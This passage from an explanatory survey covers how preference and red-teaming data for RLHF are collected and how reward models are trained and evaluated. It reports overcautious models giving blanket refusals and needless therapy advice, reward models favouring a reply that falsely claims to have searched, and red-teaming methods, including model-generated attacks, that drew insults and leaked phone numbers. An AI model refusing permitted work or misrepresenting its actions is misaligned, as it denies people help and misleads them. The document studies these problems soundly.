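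Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the extra variety helped training. They took about 5,500 opening requests from an existing dataset of conversations about values and generated candidate responses in three ways. GPT-4o stood in for a rater who always favours one of the four values, and the researchers trained two sizes of Llama on its choices. GPT-4o then compared the trained and original models' replies to 608 other requests.

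The table shows how often the trained 70-billion-parameter model won, so 50 per cent means no change. The training method was direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Value the simulated rater favoured | One model, independent replies | 21 models, independent replies | One model, replies prompted to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
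| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Drawing replies from 21 models instead of one hardly helped, because the models resembled one another. Zhang and colleagues tried four methods of adapting a model to each of the four values, on two model sizes, and prompting for replies that differed gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations. The gain was smallest for secular-rational values, which the models already tended to express. It was also usually smaller when the researchers put ten example choices in the prompt instead of training the model.

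Because GPT-4o both made the choices and scored the results, these gains show how well training picks up a consistent preference from different sets of candidates, not how much happier real users would be. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o agreed with their labels 86 per cent of the time on the traditional scale and 78 per cent on the survival scale.

Zhang and colleagues then used the method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. They told raters to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so other researchers can see where people disagree. In Anthropic's dataset, only one person judged each request, and 28 of the 115 raters made most of the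 choices. Community Alignment's raters are still not a cross-section of the public, because all of them needed some English and 69 per cent of those in India were men, but Zhang and colleagues also provide smaller subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

Replies written to differ from one another may be unlike what the policy normally writes, so a reward model trained on them alone could be poor at judging small differences between ordinary replies. Community Alignment partly guards against this by including a default reply in the first turn of each conversation. Variety also matters more in later rounds if training has narrowed what the policy writes.

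### Rating real conversations at OpenAI

Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. The news site 404 Media obtained internal documents about the project in September 2026, and Cox saw instruction guides, the rating system and some of the users' prompts.

According to these documents, a contractor reads a user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, summarises what the user wanted, and then rates and critiques several replies from ChatGPT. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, a summary of Cox's report, gives the scale as one to seven. Contractors look for flattery, condescension, emojis and stock AI phrasing. ChatGPT is also not allowed to claim human experience, for instance by starting a sentence with "as a chef".

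To write the summary, the contractor has to work out what the user wanted before she judges any replies. Like Sparrow's raters, she is judging answers to someone else's question. Sometimes she also sees a summary of the user's earlier requests to ChatGPT, which can help her but can also contain personal details. OpenAI removes usernames and filters the text, but acknowledges that the filter misses some sensitive information. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also improves its models through human review of conversations from users who have opted in.

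With a seven-point scale, raters can record that two replies are equally good or that all of them are bad, which they cannot do by only choosing one reply. But one rater's five may be another's six. Comparing scores that the same rater gave to replies in the same set avoids much of this problem.

Raters in this project pay less attention to factual accuracy than those in Sparrow's task. One guide calls for "helpful and accurate assistance", but according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), contractors flag only obvious mistakes. The article suggests that other teams check accuracy. If so, a high score in this project is mainly evidence that a reply suited the user's request and had the right style.

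One anonymous contractor said that the work was repetitive, that it paid more than $50 an hour, and that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another. If that is right, scores from different weeks may not reflect the same standard.

### Raters who use AI or don't try

A week later, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported on a wider group of OpenAI projects, again based on internal documents and interviews with unnamed people. One document indicates that some projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Another sets rules for people who check other contractors' work. They may not use AI, even for translation or grammar, or AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. They must judge the overall pattern of someone's work and must not reveal what made them suspicious.

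The accounts of dismissals come from Cox's interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time". One contractor admitted using AI and showed him what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which supplies contractors for this work, said on the record that its contracts ban the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them. None of this establishes what share of the ratings came from AI.

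A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, said they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst reply. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes the contractor as doubting that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating.

The contractor may be right, if few others do the same. Suppose conscientious raters prefer one reply to another with probability $q$, and a share $r$ of all raters choose between the two at random. The observed preference is then:

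$$(1-r)\,q+\frac{r}{2}$$

If $q$ is 80 per cent and one rater in ten chooses at random, the observed figure is 77 per cent. If those raters instead always choose the opposite of what a conscientious rater would, it is 74 per cent. The better reply still wins clearly in both cases, but the developer needs more comparisons to measure smaller differences.

Raters who rely on AI could do more harm, because their errors are less likely to cancel out. If many of them paste replies into the same chatbot, its preferences enter the data as those of many separate people.

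Raters who use a chatbot to do the task are also harder to catch. While training raters for Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues included tests in which only one reply was relevant to the request, and they removed anyone who failed twice. A person clicking at random would soon fail these tests, but a chatbot would pass easily. Zhang and colleagues therefore also asked raters to explain many of their choices in writing and removed those whose explanations appeared to come from AI.

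## How do raters probe a model for violations?

Choosing the best of several replies tells a developer little about rare failures. Someone who asks about stale bread almost never gets a threat, so a reward model trained on such conversations has few examples of threats to learn from. Glaese and colleagues found that rule violations were rare unless a person was trying to cause them. Sparrow's raters held 14,576 probing conversations, in which they tried to make the model break a rule. If a model broke a given rule in one ordinary conversation out of a thousand, the same number of ordinary conversations would contain about 15 violations of that rule. In the ratings used to train the rule reward model, which came from probing and some unscripted conversations, raters marked the rule against threats as broken 9 per cent of the time and the rule against claiming feelings or opinions 41 per cent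 of the time.

### One rule at a time

In Sparrow's probing task, each rater had an assigned rule, such as the one against making assumptions about the user. The instructions asked her to pick a topic on which Sparrow might break the rule, then hold a reasonable conversation and try to steer Sparrow into breaking it. She wrote the user's lines, then judged the outcome on a five-point scale from "definitely" broken to "definitely" followed. Glaese and colleagues discarded the "unsure" answers in the middle and reduced the rest to broken or followed.

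Sparrow's rules are short and self-contained because a rater might get a different one in every conversation. Some rules also describe an acceptable reply. Under the rule on medical advice, for example, Sparrow should suggest seeing a doctor instead of giving advice, but it may discuss general questions about biology and medicine.

The label covers the whole conversation, so it does not show which reply broke the rule. It also comes from the rater who just spent several minutes trying to make the model break that rule, and who may see a violation where others would not.

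### Specific rules or a general one

The experiment that mixed Sparrow's normal prompt with a weaker one tested whether the detailed rules were worth the extra effort. In about half of its 1,078 conversations, the rater tried to get the prompted baseline to break one specific harm rule. In the rest, the rater targeted a general rule against harmful statements, and the instructions listed the specific rules as examples. Other raters then judged every conversation against every rule. For each conversation, two people judged each rule, and no one judged more than five rules.

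Raters who targeted a specific rule were more likely to get the model to break it than raters who aimed at harm in general. The difference was especially clear for financial advice, which few people think of when asked to make a chatbot do harm, even with the rule in front of them. A developer who lacks examples of one kind of failure can therefore get them by assigning raters the rule it violates.

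Judges also agreed more about specific rules. Glaese and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck. If $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels fell at random, then:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 for whether it broke the general harm rule. If two judges each marked a fifth of the conversations as harmful, they would disagree on 32 per cent of them by chance ($2\times0.2\times0.8$). They would disagree on about 20 per cent with an alpha of 0.37 and about 15 per cent with an alpha of 0.53.

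That gain is useful but not dramatic, and it does not hold for every rule. Agreement was low on subtle rules, such as the one against microaggressions, and in the middle of the range for the general rule.

At least 19 of the conversations that targeted the general rule exposed harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. Glaese and colleagues give the total number of these conversations as 540 in one place and 566 in another, so the share is about 3 per cent either way. Specific rules are better for collecting labelled examples of known failures, but a general rule is worth a small part of the budget because it helps raters discover which rules are missing.

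Google DeepMind's *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) later made the task more elaborate. It gave 225 attackers instructions that software had assembled from up to five parts: the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the attacker's choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target. The attackers produced 8,360 dialogues. Two other people rated each dialogue on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating.

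Despite this care, agreement between raters (alpha) was only 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for a simple broken-or-not judgement. Raters disagreed about whether a harmful stereotype in a fictional story was a violation. Some blamed the attacker when the model behaved well at first but broke the rule later.

When an attack targeted a demographic group, judges from that group were also more likely to mark the hate speech rule as broken, doing so in 50 per cent of dialogues compared with 41 per cent for judges outside the group. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

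Weidinger and colleagues also compared their dialogues with two earlier collections whose attackers had freer instructions, one from Anthropic and one from an event at the hacker conference DEFCON. The freer instructions did not lead to broader coverage. Anthropic's attackers kept returning to crime and other malicious uses, and DEFCON's attackers to passwords and personal data. The collections also differ in their models and participants, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with what happened with financial advice in Sparrow's experiment.

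### When raters pick the worse reply

Anthropic's crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies from the model without a list of rules, and at each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies. Bai and colleagues wanted them to be able to push the model as far as possible. In training, the reply they hadn't picked counted as the better one.

Having crowdworkers pick the more harmful reply at each turn is a good way to find failures, but it teaches good behaviour poorly. Suppose a crowdworker asks for help with a crime, and the model offers a partial answer and a full one. The crowdworker picks the full answer, so the conversation continues as if the model had agreed to help. After a few turns, most choices are between a bad reply and a worse one. The reward model learns that less help with the crime is better, and a flat refusal becomes the safest way to score well. The training data rarely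 includes a reply that explains what is wrong with the request and tries to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues call this missing skill "hostage negotiation", and write that beyond the first turn their models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like.

Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing only requires the model to recognise a harmful request, which is easier to learn than being useful. Bai and colleagues found that the policy's harmlessness scores were already at the top end of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were still well within that range. Training had continued after the model had learned what it could about harmlessness from the data.

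They partly fixed this by giving the policy a larger share of ordinary requests during RLHF. They also advise other developers to have raters choose the better reply, even while attacking. In early trials, though, some crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding the least harmful reply, and made mistakes. Having someone other than the attacker judge the replies, as Weidinger and colleagues did, might avoid the confusion.

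Sparrow's rules gave some protection against blanket refusal. Glaese and colleagues point out that a model that declines every request never breaks a harm rule. But other rules require Sparrow to address the user's question, and raters comparing responses to a question about stale bread would usually prefer an answer to a refusal.

OpenAI had a similar problem. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that without precise instructions, annotators can produce data that makes a model overly cautious or judgmental. They wrote explicit rules for good behaviour, including how a refusal should sound, and had a language model grade responses against them. Their method reached 97.1 on an F1 score that reflects the balance between safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

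A year later, OpenAI changed what the reward model rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each response for helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal well and offering a constructive alternative. Suppose a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that gives reasons and suggests something safe might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. A full answer to a dangerous request gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is, because its safety score is 0. Training on this reward encourages the policy to give explained refusals with safe alternatives, which were missing from Anthropic's data.

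Yuan and colleagues tested a safety training method that aims to replace bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. They trained two models that differed only in their safety training and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method was safer on requests that could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. The method also made models substantially more helpful across these tests and a comparison of released models. OpenAI used it in GPT-5. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of work with the same aim.

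### Models that write the attacks

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to attack another in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They targeted DeepMind's Gopher with a dialogue prompt, the forerunner of Sparrow's baseline. They gave Gopher without the dialogue prompt the start of a list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote 500,000 different questions. The prompted model answered them all, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7 per cent) as offensive.

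These failures were unlike the ones people had found. Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with the opening questions in an earlier dataset, for which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots. In the workers' dataset, 36 per cent of the questions were offensive, compared with 2.3 per cent of the generated ones. Most of the generated questions read like small talk, yet the prompted model answered some with insults, crude remarks or offensive jokes. One of these jokes, about people with dyslexia, appears 546 times in Gopher's training data. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not occur in the workers' dataset. The generated questions show what a friendly user might encounter by accident, which adds to what paid attackers show about hostile users.

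The method can also target a particular failure, such as giving out phone numbers. Perez and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies contained a phone number. Some of the numbers belonged to real people, and in other cases the model gave out a suicide helpline in the wrong context.

Training the attacking model with reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output as the reward, can make its questions more effective. The most aggressive version drew an offensive reply more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the same word. With a stronger KL penalty, the attacking model's questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by humans.

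The method's weak point is the classifier, which was trained on the human dataset and may well miss kinds of offence that those workers never provoked. Nobody checked all 18,444 replies by hand. Perez and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to human probing, and Sparrow's builders used it that way. Raters supplied the labelled violations, and a prompted Chinchilla wrote additional questions on topics such as medicine and law to train the policy.

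### Protecting raters, and what it costs

Probing can upset the people who do it. Glaese and colleagues limited how much data they collected for sensitive rules, let raters skip any task without penalty, and asked raters after each harmful task whether it had affected them more than similar work without harmful language. Of 533 surveys about probing, 12 (2.3 per cent) reported a worse effect, compared with 13 of the 209 people (6.2 per cent) who read and labelled other people's conversations. Readers see the harmful text before they can decide to skip it, which may explain part of the difference. Ganguli and colleagues also thought reviewing might be the riskier task, so they limited it to workers they knew better and showed them a preview of each transcript first.

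*AURA* (2024), a study of people who review or provoke harmful content for a living, found poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness to danger that lasted long after the work ended. Some participants also suffered moral injury, a lasting guilt about having acted against their own values, and for some of them the guilt came from provoking harmful content.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that provoking harm is different work from reviewing it, because the attacker has to imagine a malicious person and play the part. It cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a learner they knew was simulated. Much of the paper's case relies on such parallels, but its argument that employers should treat probing as a workplace hazard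 is reasonable.

Sparrow's low figures do not contradict this. The surveys came right after short tasks, so they could not detect harm that builds up over months, and people who disliked the work could leave. Glaese and colleagues suspect that mixing harmful rules with harmless ones also helped, but they did not test this. Some raters still felt bad about what they had typed, and the researchers clarified in the instructions that nobody would take it as the rater's own opinion. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists further precautions, including regular breaks, mood monitoring and a choice of topics.

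Such care leaves less data on the worst harms. For some of the rules, the table shows how many ratings Glaese and colleagues collected and whether they list the rule as one where training did not make Sparrow more resistant to attack.

| Rule against | Ratings collected | Marked as broken | Listed as not improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming feelings or opinions | 4,302 | 41% | No |
| Medical advice | 1,168 | 19% | Yes |
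| Legal advice | 1,022 | 8% | Yes |
| Financial advice | 1,013 | 16% | No |
| Insults | 562 | 14% | Yes |
| Stereotypes | 546 | 14% | Yes |
| Threats | 517 | 9% | No |
| Microaggressions | 515 | 10% | Yes |
| Sexual aggression | 284 | 13% | No |

Glaese and colleagues suggest that rules with less data improved least. The stereotype, insult and microaggression rules fit this explanation, but others fit it less well. Sexual aggression had the fewest ratings of any rule, yet it is not among the rules that improved least. Medical and legal advice are among them, although they had about twice as many ratings as insults. For medical advice and stereotypes, the web pages that Sparrow found in support of bad answers are at least as likely a cause. A shortage of data probably contributed, but nobody has tested how much.

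### Does repeated probing pay off?

When probing data is scarce, it matters whether a developer collects it all at once or in rounds, against each improved model. The best controlled evidence comes from a simpler task than dialogue. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) trained models to decide whether a paragraph shows that a given sentence is true. Three groups of crowdworkers wrote the sentences for ten paragraphs. One group worked without a model, another earned a bonus for each sentence that fooled a fixed model, and the third earned the same bonus against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group completed 20 rounds of 550 sentences, and other workers checked the labels.

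For the first four rounds, training on ordinary sentences produced the most accurate model. By the end, the model trained on attacks against the updated opponent made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences, on a test that experts wrote without trying to fool any particular model. It also beat the model trained on attacks against a fixed opponent. Workers found the updated opponent increasingly hard to fool and responded with more varied and complex sentences. The model trained on those sentences reached a final accuracy of 84.4 per cent, still well below the human figure of 93.2 per cent.

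Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but in the long run far fewer of them gave the same accuracy. The benefit was also narrow, since all three models did about equally well on outside datasets. Wallace and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kaushik and colleagues in which a single round of adversarial data helped only on adversarial tests.

If these results carry over to dialogue, one or two rounds of probing probably won't improve a model's general behaviour, and a developer who plans many rounds should have raters probe updated versions of the model. Anthropic's 2022 project instead collected its harmlessness comparisons from the context-distilled model, a small share of them with reranking, and none from the policies it trained with RLHF. Sparrow's raters probed many versions of the model as training went on.

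*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), in work on small language models, describes an automated way to keep attacks current as the model changes. For each attack, the software scores several of the model's replies for helpfulness and safety. It keeps the attack for the next stage of training if at least one reply is above a threshold for helpfulness and below one for safety, which indicates that the model gave a competent answer to a request it should have declined. Attacks that no longer work should therefore drop out of the training set as the model improves.

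## How are reward models trained on these judgements?

Most reward models are language models with the last step replaced. A language model turns its internal representation of a text into a probability for each possible next token. In a reward model, an added layer turns that representation into a single score instead. Glaese and colleagues built Sparrow's preference reward model from Chinchilla this way, and developers still use the method. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the model produced by supervised fine-tuning as the usual starting point. The reward models in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) start from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy.

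### From choices to scores

A rater who picks one response out of three gives no number for any of them. Training therefore looks for scores that would make the raters' actual choices likely. It assumes that a response with score $r_b$ wins against the others with this probability, known as a softmax:

$$P(b\text{ is chosen})=\frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

With only two responses, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952:

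$$P(1\text{ beats }2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice, $-\log P(b\text{ is chosen})$. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimize the average loss.

Suppose the question is again why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. The rater sees three replies, and the software adds a fourth from an unrelated conversation.

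| Response | Score $r$ | $e^r$ | Probability | Loss if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starch hardens faster in the cold | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| The air in the fridge is dry | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.28 | 1.27 |
| How to freeze a loaf | −0.3 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 2.07 |
| See a doctor about a tingling leg | −2.0 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 3.77 |

If the rater picks the starch explanation, the loss is about 0.57, which matches that response's probability only by coincidence. Training raises the score of the chosen response in proportion to $1-0.57=0.43$ and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities of 0.28, 0.13 and 0.02. If the rater picks the advice on freezing instead, training raises that response's score in proportion to 0.87, about twice as much. Choices to which the reward model gave a low probability therefore change it most, whether they reflect a real preference or a careless click.

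Adding the same constant $c$ to every score changes nothing:

$$\frac{e^{r_b+c}}{\sum_i e^{r_i+c}}=\frac{e^c\,e^{r_b}}{e^c\sum_i e^{r_i}}=\frac{e^{r_b}}{\sum_i e^{r_i}}$$

Scores of 11.2, 10.5, 9.7 and 8.0 would give the same probabilities and the same loss, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this constant can differ from one request to the next. The comparisons fix only the differences between responses to the same request, so the scores have no absolute zero. A score of 1.2 for an answer about bread and 0.9 for one about tax therefore does not make the bread answer better, and a high score may mean only that the alternatives were worse.

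### What Sparrow's builders added

Sparrow's preference data contained about 73,000 comparisons. Nearly a third came from GopherCite, an earlier DeepMind system that answered single questions with quoted evidence. Glaese and colleagues split comparisons with more than two responses into pairs, each matching the winner with one of the losers. They then added a distractor to each pair, which was a response picked at random from the rest of the data.

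Distractors train the reward model to penalise off-topic answers. Most candidate answers to a question about bread are about bread, so raters' choices alone include few completely irrelevant answers. If the reward model scored the leg advice at 1.2, the same as the starch explanation, the loss in the example would rise from 0.57 to 1.00. The distractors also require no rater time.

The full loss has three parts:

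$$L=\alpha L_{\text{evidence}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{preference}}+\beta\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big)^2$$

The evidence part trains a second output of the same reward model. For each answer with a quoted passage, this output learns to predict whether raters called the answer both plausible and supported.

The last part pulls the scores towards zero on average, so adding a constant to every score now changes the loss. A score of zero then represents a typical response, and Glaese and colleagues used this to handle comparisons in which raters called every option poor. They computed the loss as if the comparison contained one more response, a "phantom" with a fixed score of 0, and treated it as the winner, which pushes the real scores below zero. With the four scores in the table, the phantom would have a probability of 0.15 and the loss would be 1.92, so training would lower all four scores. Where raters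 could declare a tie, the target for a tie was an equal probability for each response.

For answers that used a web search, the reward model was also trained on two shortened versions, one ending after the search query and the other after the search result. This taught it to score a search before the policy had written an answer.

### A separate model for the rules

Bai and colleagues trained a single preference reward model on both their helpfulness comparisons and their probing comparisons. Models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the fuller answer tends to be ranked higher when a request is innocent and lower when it is harmful. Larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two.

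Glaese and colleagues trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement. Their rule reward model, which estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule, keeps Chinchilla's ability to predict words. It receives the conversation and the rule in a fixed text that ends with the question of whether Sparrow followed the rule, and training raises the probability of "Yes" or "No" according to the rater's label. The probability of "No" is used as the estimated probability of a violation.

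If that estimate is $q$, the loss is $-\log q$ when the rater marked the rule as broken and $-\log(1-q)$ when she did not. For the conversation in which the model claims to love rye bread, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.2 gives 1.61. Unlike a preference score, the estimate has a fixed scale, so a developer can compare it across conversations.

Because the rule is part of the input, one model covers all the rules and can use what Chinchilla had already learned about words such as "threatening". The rule comes after the conversation in the fixed text, so the software can process the conversation once and reuse the result for every rule.

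Glaese and colleagues compared this design with a general safety classifier, using 538 conversations in which raters had tried to break a specific rule. They trained on 70 per cent of the conversations and tested on the rest, counting a rule as broken if at least one of two raters thought so. The general classifier was trained only on whether a conversation had broken any rule. The rule reward model was trained on the label for each rule, and they used its highest estimate across the rules to predict whether any rule had been broken.

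They compared the two by AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct alarms against false ones as the threshold for an alarm changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen conversation with a violation, $x^+$, gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one without, $x^-$:

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(q(x^+)>q(x^-)\big)$$

The rule reward model scored 0.85 and the general classifier 0.77, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. With half the training data, they scored 0.81 and 0.69, so the rule reward model did better with half the data than the general classifier did with all of it. Needing less data matters most for harms on which developers want to collect as little data as possible.

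The result is better evidence for Sparrow's design as a whole than for specific rules. The general classifier used an added output layer instead of answering "Yes" or "No", so the two models differed in how they produced their output as well as in their labels. The test set also had only about 160 conversations.

### Can the scores be trusted as probabilities?

AUC and accuracy depend only on order. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores, so it matters whether a given gap between two scores corresponds to the right probability. A reward model is calibrated if raters choose the higher-scoring response as often as the scores imply. For a gap of $\Delta$, that is:

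$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}$$

Raters should choose the higher-scoring response 52 per cent of the time when the score gap is 0.1, 73 per cent when it is 1, and 88 per cent when it is 2. Bai and colleagues checked this by grouping held-out comparisons by score gap. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the predicted rates very closely. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, meaning that raters chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than predicted.

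A reward model can be calibrated without being accurate. Raters often disagree, and in Sparrow's three-way evaluations they agreed on the best response only 67 per cent of the time. A reward model that has correctly learned how often raters disagree will give many pairs nearly equal scores. Calibration lets developers convert a gain in score into an expected win rate, as long as the responses resemble those in the training data.

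That condition weakens as the policy improves, because more pairs then contain two high-scoring responses, and Bai and colleagues' reward models were less accurate on such pairs. Part of that drop is harmless, since a calibrated model should be less accurate when two scores are close. But the training data also had too few excellent responses, which is a real weakness. Bai and colleagues concluded that further training would bring diminishing returns once a policy scored highly, which was one of their reasons for collecting new comparisons from improved policies.

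The reward models also failed on some human-written text. Bai and colleagues tested them on pairs of replies that Anthropic had written earlier to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Accuracy was 86 per cent, but in three cases the reward model was confidently wrong. In each, it favoured a thorough-sounding but misleading answer over an admission of ignorance.

In the worst case, the reward model strongly preferred the worse of two replies to a user who asked how US presidential elections work. The better reply admits that it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. The one the model preferred claims to have searched already and gives a fluent account of the Electoral College with several errors, such as putting the total number of electors at 270, which is the number needed to win (there are 538).

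Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model was badly wrong because it had been trained only on model-written responses. Its data contained nothing like the answer a researcher had written to be polished and subtly wrong. Adding human-written responses would help with this. The raters' habits are another likely cause. They rarely checked facts, so they would often have preferred a fluent answer with errors to "I don't know" in the training data too, and only better-informed judgements would help with that.

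### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Testing a reward model on held-out comparisons takes far less compute than training a policy with it. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) ran their benchmark on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model in about eight minutes, while each of their reinforcement learning runs took two days on 16 processors. Developers would save a lot of compute if a reward model's benchmark score predicted how well the trained policy would perform.

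*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench (2024) tended to produce worse policies after RLHF.

RewardBench 2 is harder than the original RewardBench, and leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it. For most of its 1,865 requests, the reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25 per cent. Other questions, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, have several right answers and test whether the model avoids strongly preferring one of them over the others.

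Malik and colleagues checked the benchmark against both main uses of a reward model. For reranking, they had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from other tests. Benchmark scores correlated very strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses. For reinforcement learning, they trained the same policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

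| Reward model | Number | Benchmark score | Reranking result | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu 3, matching training requests | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu 3, preference labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu 3, different training requests | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

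The benchmark identified very bad reward models. Among the nine reasonable ones in the first row, a gap of almost 19 points on the benchmark made hardly any difference to the policy. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were built from Llama, and they were the best at reranking but among the worst for training.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one reason why accuracy is not enough. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average. Suppose one reward model gives three equally likely replies scores of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.8, and another gives them 0.11, 0.10 and 0.09. Both rank the replies correctly, but the second gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the spread of scores over responses $y$ that the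 policy $\pi$ is likely to write for a request $x$:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Multiplying all the scores by ten would not solve the problem in general, because a reward model's scores can have a normal range overall but differ widely only between responses that the policy hardly ever produces. Razin and colleagues proved that if the scores vary little across the policy's own responses, the true quality of those responses can rise only slowly, however accurate the reward model is.

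They then tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong existing reward model in place of human judgement. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but compressed the gaps between scores. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that correctly ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's own pairs. In the first couple of passes through the training data, one imperfect reward model worked better than training directly on the simulated human judgement.

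After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's true improvement, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures come from six reward models, including the one built to have low variance, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of its usual size. Accuracy mattered more in longer training, where an inaccurate reward model can eventually make the policy worse. For reranking, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, which fits the high correlation that Malik and colleagues found.

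The choice of responses used to measure a reward model's accuracy also matters. A reward model that Razin and colleagues trained only on responses from other models was right on 76 per cent of pairs of such responses, but on only 59 per cent of pairs written by the policy. Reward models like this one did a poor job of training the policy. This supports having raters judge the policy's own responses, and it means that a public benchmark full of other models' text can overstate how good a reward model is.

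Some mistakes also do more damage than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that an error on a response scoring below the policy's average usually does little harm, because training makes that response rarer anyway. An error can even help. Suppose the policy often gives a vague but acceptable answer about stale bread and seldom gives the starch explanation. If the vague answer scores 0.8 and the good one scores 1, training may first make the vague answer dominant and can keep it dominant for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the vague answer −1, the policy moves towards the good one sooner. The proof covers a simplified policy with a single request, though small experiments gave similar results.

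Shang and colleagues used this idea to define a version of accuracy that doesn't count mistakes when the inferior responses score below the policy's average. They trained four policies with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

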